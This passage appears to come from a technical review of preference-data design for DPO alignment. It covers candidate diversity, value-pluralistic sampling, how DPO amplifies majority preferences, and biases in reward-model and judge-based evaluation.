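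The results are weak evidence against diversity itself. In the three worst datasets, an outside source supplied every chosen response and the model supplied every rejected one, so the source predicted the label perfectly. When a reward model picked both responses from a pool of 11 models, any model could supply either one, and attack success fell by more than half. Widening the pool from 6 models to 11 lowered attack success further for four of the six models. If diversity were the problem, the widest pool should have had the highest attack success.

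The three worst datasets also had no check that the chosen response was the safer one. After safety fine-tuning, a model's own answer to a harmful request may well be a refusal, and labelling it "rejected" trains the model away from refusing. Razin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in refusals when most pairs contained two refusals. High-quality chosen responses did not protect safety either, since GPT-4o's answers were presumably better than those of a 7-billion-parameter model.

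Using each model's own responses still gave the lowest attack success for all six models, perhaps because on-policy data helps. The reward model may also have scored responses from some models in the pool higher, so that a response's source still partly predicted its label.

But that ranking depends on the safety measure. A second measure counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. By this measure, the 11-model pool did better than the model's own responses in five cases and tied in the sixth, with an average attack success rate of 36% against 54%. This measure is crude, since one model scored 89% on it but only 3% according to GPT-4o, presumably because the model gave harmless answers without using a refusal phrase.

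A fairer test of diversity would draw both responses to each prompt from the same model and use different models for different prompts. The data would then include many styles, but no model's style would predict the label.

### Why similar responses hide disagreement

Recruiting varied annotators doesn't help if the responses they compare don't differ on the values the annotators disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds, so this difference won't appear in their labels, however many people take part.

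To see how often this happens, they asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that expressed different values. The values came from two dimensions of the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

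On average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled independently from one model included a traditional response. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and only 8% of random pairs would contain exactly one traditional response. Labels on the other 92% of pairs would provide no information about who prefers traditional responses.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They implement it by asking a single model to write four responses together that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%.

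They then tested whether models could learn each value from three sets of candidates. The prompts came from PRISM, a preference dataset with 1,500 annotators. GPT-4o chose the response that better expressed the target value, and later judged the trained models by the same standard. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO against the original model.

| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated |
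|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

These results are among the strongest evidence that candidate diversity helps. They also show that the number of generators is a poor measure of that diversity, since using 21 models worked only slightly better than using one.

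However, the margin and the quality of the chosen responses also changed, if we measure both by the target value. When the target is traditional values, a set that includes a plainly traditional response has a more traditional chosen response and a wider gap between it and the others. SFT on the chosen responses alone averaged a 69% win rate across the four values with negatively correlated samples, compared with 51% with independent samples from one model. Much of the benefit of diversity here therefore comes from better chosen responses, which independent sampling rarely produces.

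Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same responses. The experiments above used labels from GPT-4o, not from these people, so they don't show how well a model trained on Community Alignment would fit the annotators' preferences.

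### How DPO treats minority preferences

Even when the data record a disagreement, standard DPO can exaggerate the majority's side. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, 40% prefer response B, and the reference model writes both equally often. The implicit margin that best fits these labels is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the trained model's odds of writing A rather than B are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it writes A 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would write A 60% of the time.

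In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) built dialogues from survey answers on global issues. Each opinion appeared among the chosen responses in proportion to how many people in a given country held it, and the rejected opinions were drawn at random. During DPO, the implicit margin grew on test pairs that favoured the most common opinion, but it stayed negative and kept falling on pairs that favoured the rarest one.

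They also measured the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, between the model's opinions and the survey's. For Pythia-2.8B and American opinions, it rose from 0.122 after SFT to 0.352 after DPO. Their alternative trains the model first to state opinions at the surveyed rates and then to write a matching response, which reduced the distance to 0.068. But this method requires data that identify the opinion behind each response.

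The choice of candidates can also decide which group DPO favours. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that when users have different rewards, DPO ranks a response by how often a random user would prefer it to a random alternative from the dataset. In one of their examples, two equally large groups give these rewards to three responses:

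| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If the first two responses are equally common and the third makes up 2% of the data, DPO ranks response 2 highest. If the third makes up 4%, DPO ranks response 1 highest, although nobody's preferences have changed. This happens even with unlimited labels. Adding varied candidate responses can therefore change whose preferences the model favors, as well as how accurately it learns them.

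*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) compares datasets with varied and uniform preferences. The method replaces DPO's constant β with a distribution learned during training, to represent differences in how strongly people hold their preferences. Everyone still shares one ranking, so it doesn't represent differences in what they prefer. The varied datasets are PRISM and Community Alignment, and the uniform one is HH-RLHF, which had far fewer annotators. The table gives win rates against a fine-tuned model for two versions of the method with different distributions.

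| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

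Imai and colleagues conclude that the method helps most where preferences vary. The Pythia results fit this, but with Llama the log-normal version gained about as much on HH-RLHF as on PRISM, and almost nothing on Community Alignment. They also expect the method to behave like ordinary DPO where preferences are uniform, but the gamma version lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. All these results are win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo, so they don't measure whether the models serve any particular group better.

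Imai and colleagues used the annotators' own labels to measure the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses. After ordinary DPO, the gap tended to be smaller for the less common education groups, which an average over all pairs conceals. On PRISM, MixDPO increased the gap when they gave every group equal weight. But a lower β could also widen the gap without improving the ranking, because a preference probability of 80% corresponds to a difference of 14 between the two log-ratios when β is 0.1, and 28 when β is 0.05.

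### How an evaluation can favour one explanation

Researchers usually measure both the margin and chosen quality with a reward model. If the same reward model evaluates the trained model, data selected for either property have an advantage over data selected for diversity. In the online DPO experiments by Oh and colleagues, where one judge assessed both the training data and the trained models, some models had high win rates despite large losses in benchmark accuracy. Using a second reward model for evaluation reduces this advantage, but less so if both reward models were trained on similar data.

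Measuring gains with a judge that rewards length or style makes the chosen-quality explanation in particular look stronger. Feuer and colleagues edited the answers of a high-scoring model and had a judge score them again. The score fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, by 63% when they compressed the answers, and by 96% when they made them sarcastic. A model trained on long, polished chosen responses could therefore outscore one trained on chosen responses that are more often correct. AlpacaEval's length correction addresses only part of this bias.

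Unequal data sizes can make a selection rule look better than it is. For example, Qi and colleagues selected a tenth of the Skywork dataset that did better than the full dataset, but a random tenth achieved more than half of that gain. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) controls for size in supervised fine-tuning by giving random, loss-based, quality-based and diversity-based selection the same number of tokens.

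Unequal tuning is harder to spot. Imai and colleagues tried three learning rates for their distribution of β but left ordinary DPO's β at 0.1, so tuning could account for part of MixDPO's lead. Zhang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on their three sets of candidates, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty was usually 0.4 with independent samples, to stop the model from collapsing into refusals, but only 0.1 with negatively correlated ones, which lets the model move further towards the target value. For traditional values, however, the penalty was 0.1 for both, and the win rates were still 51% with independent samples and 83% with negatively correlated ones, so the penalty can't explain that difference.
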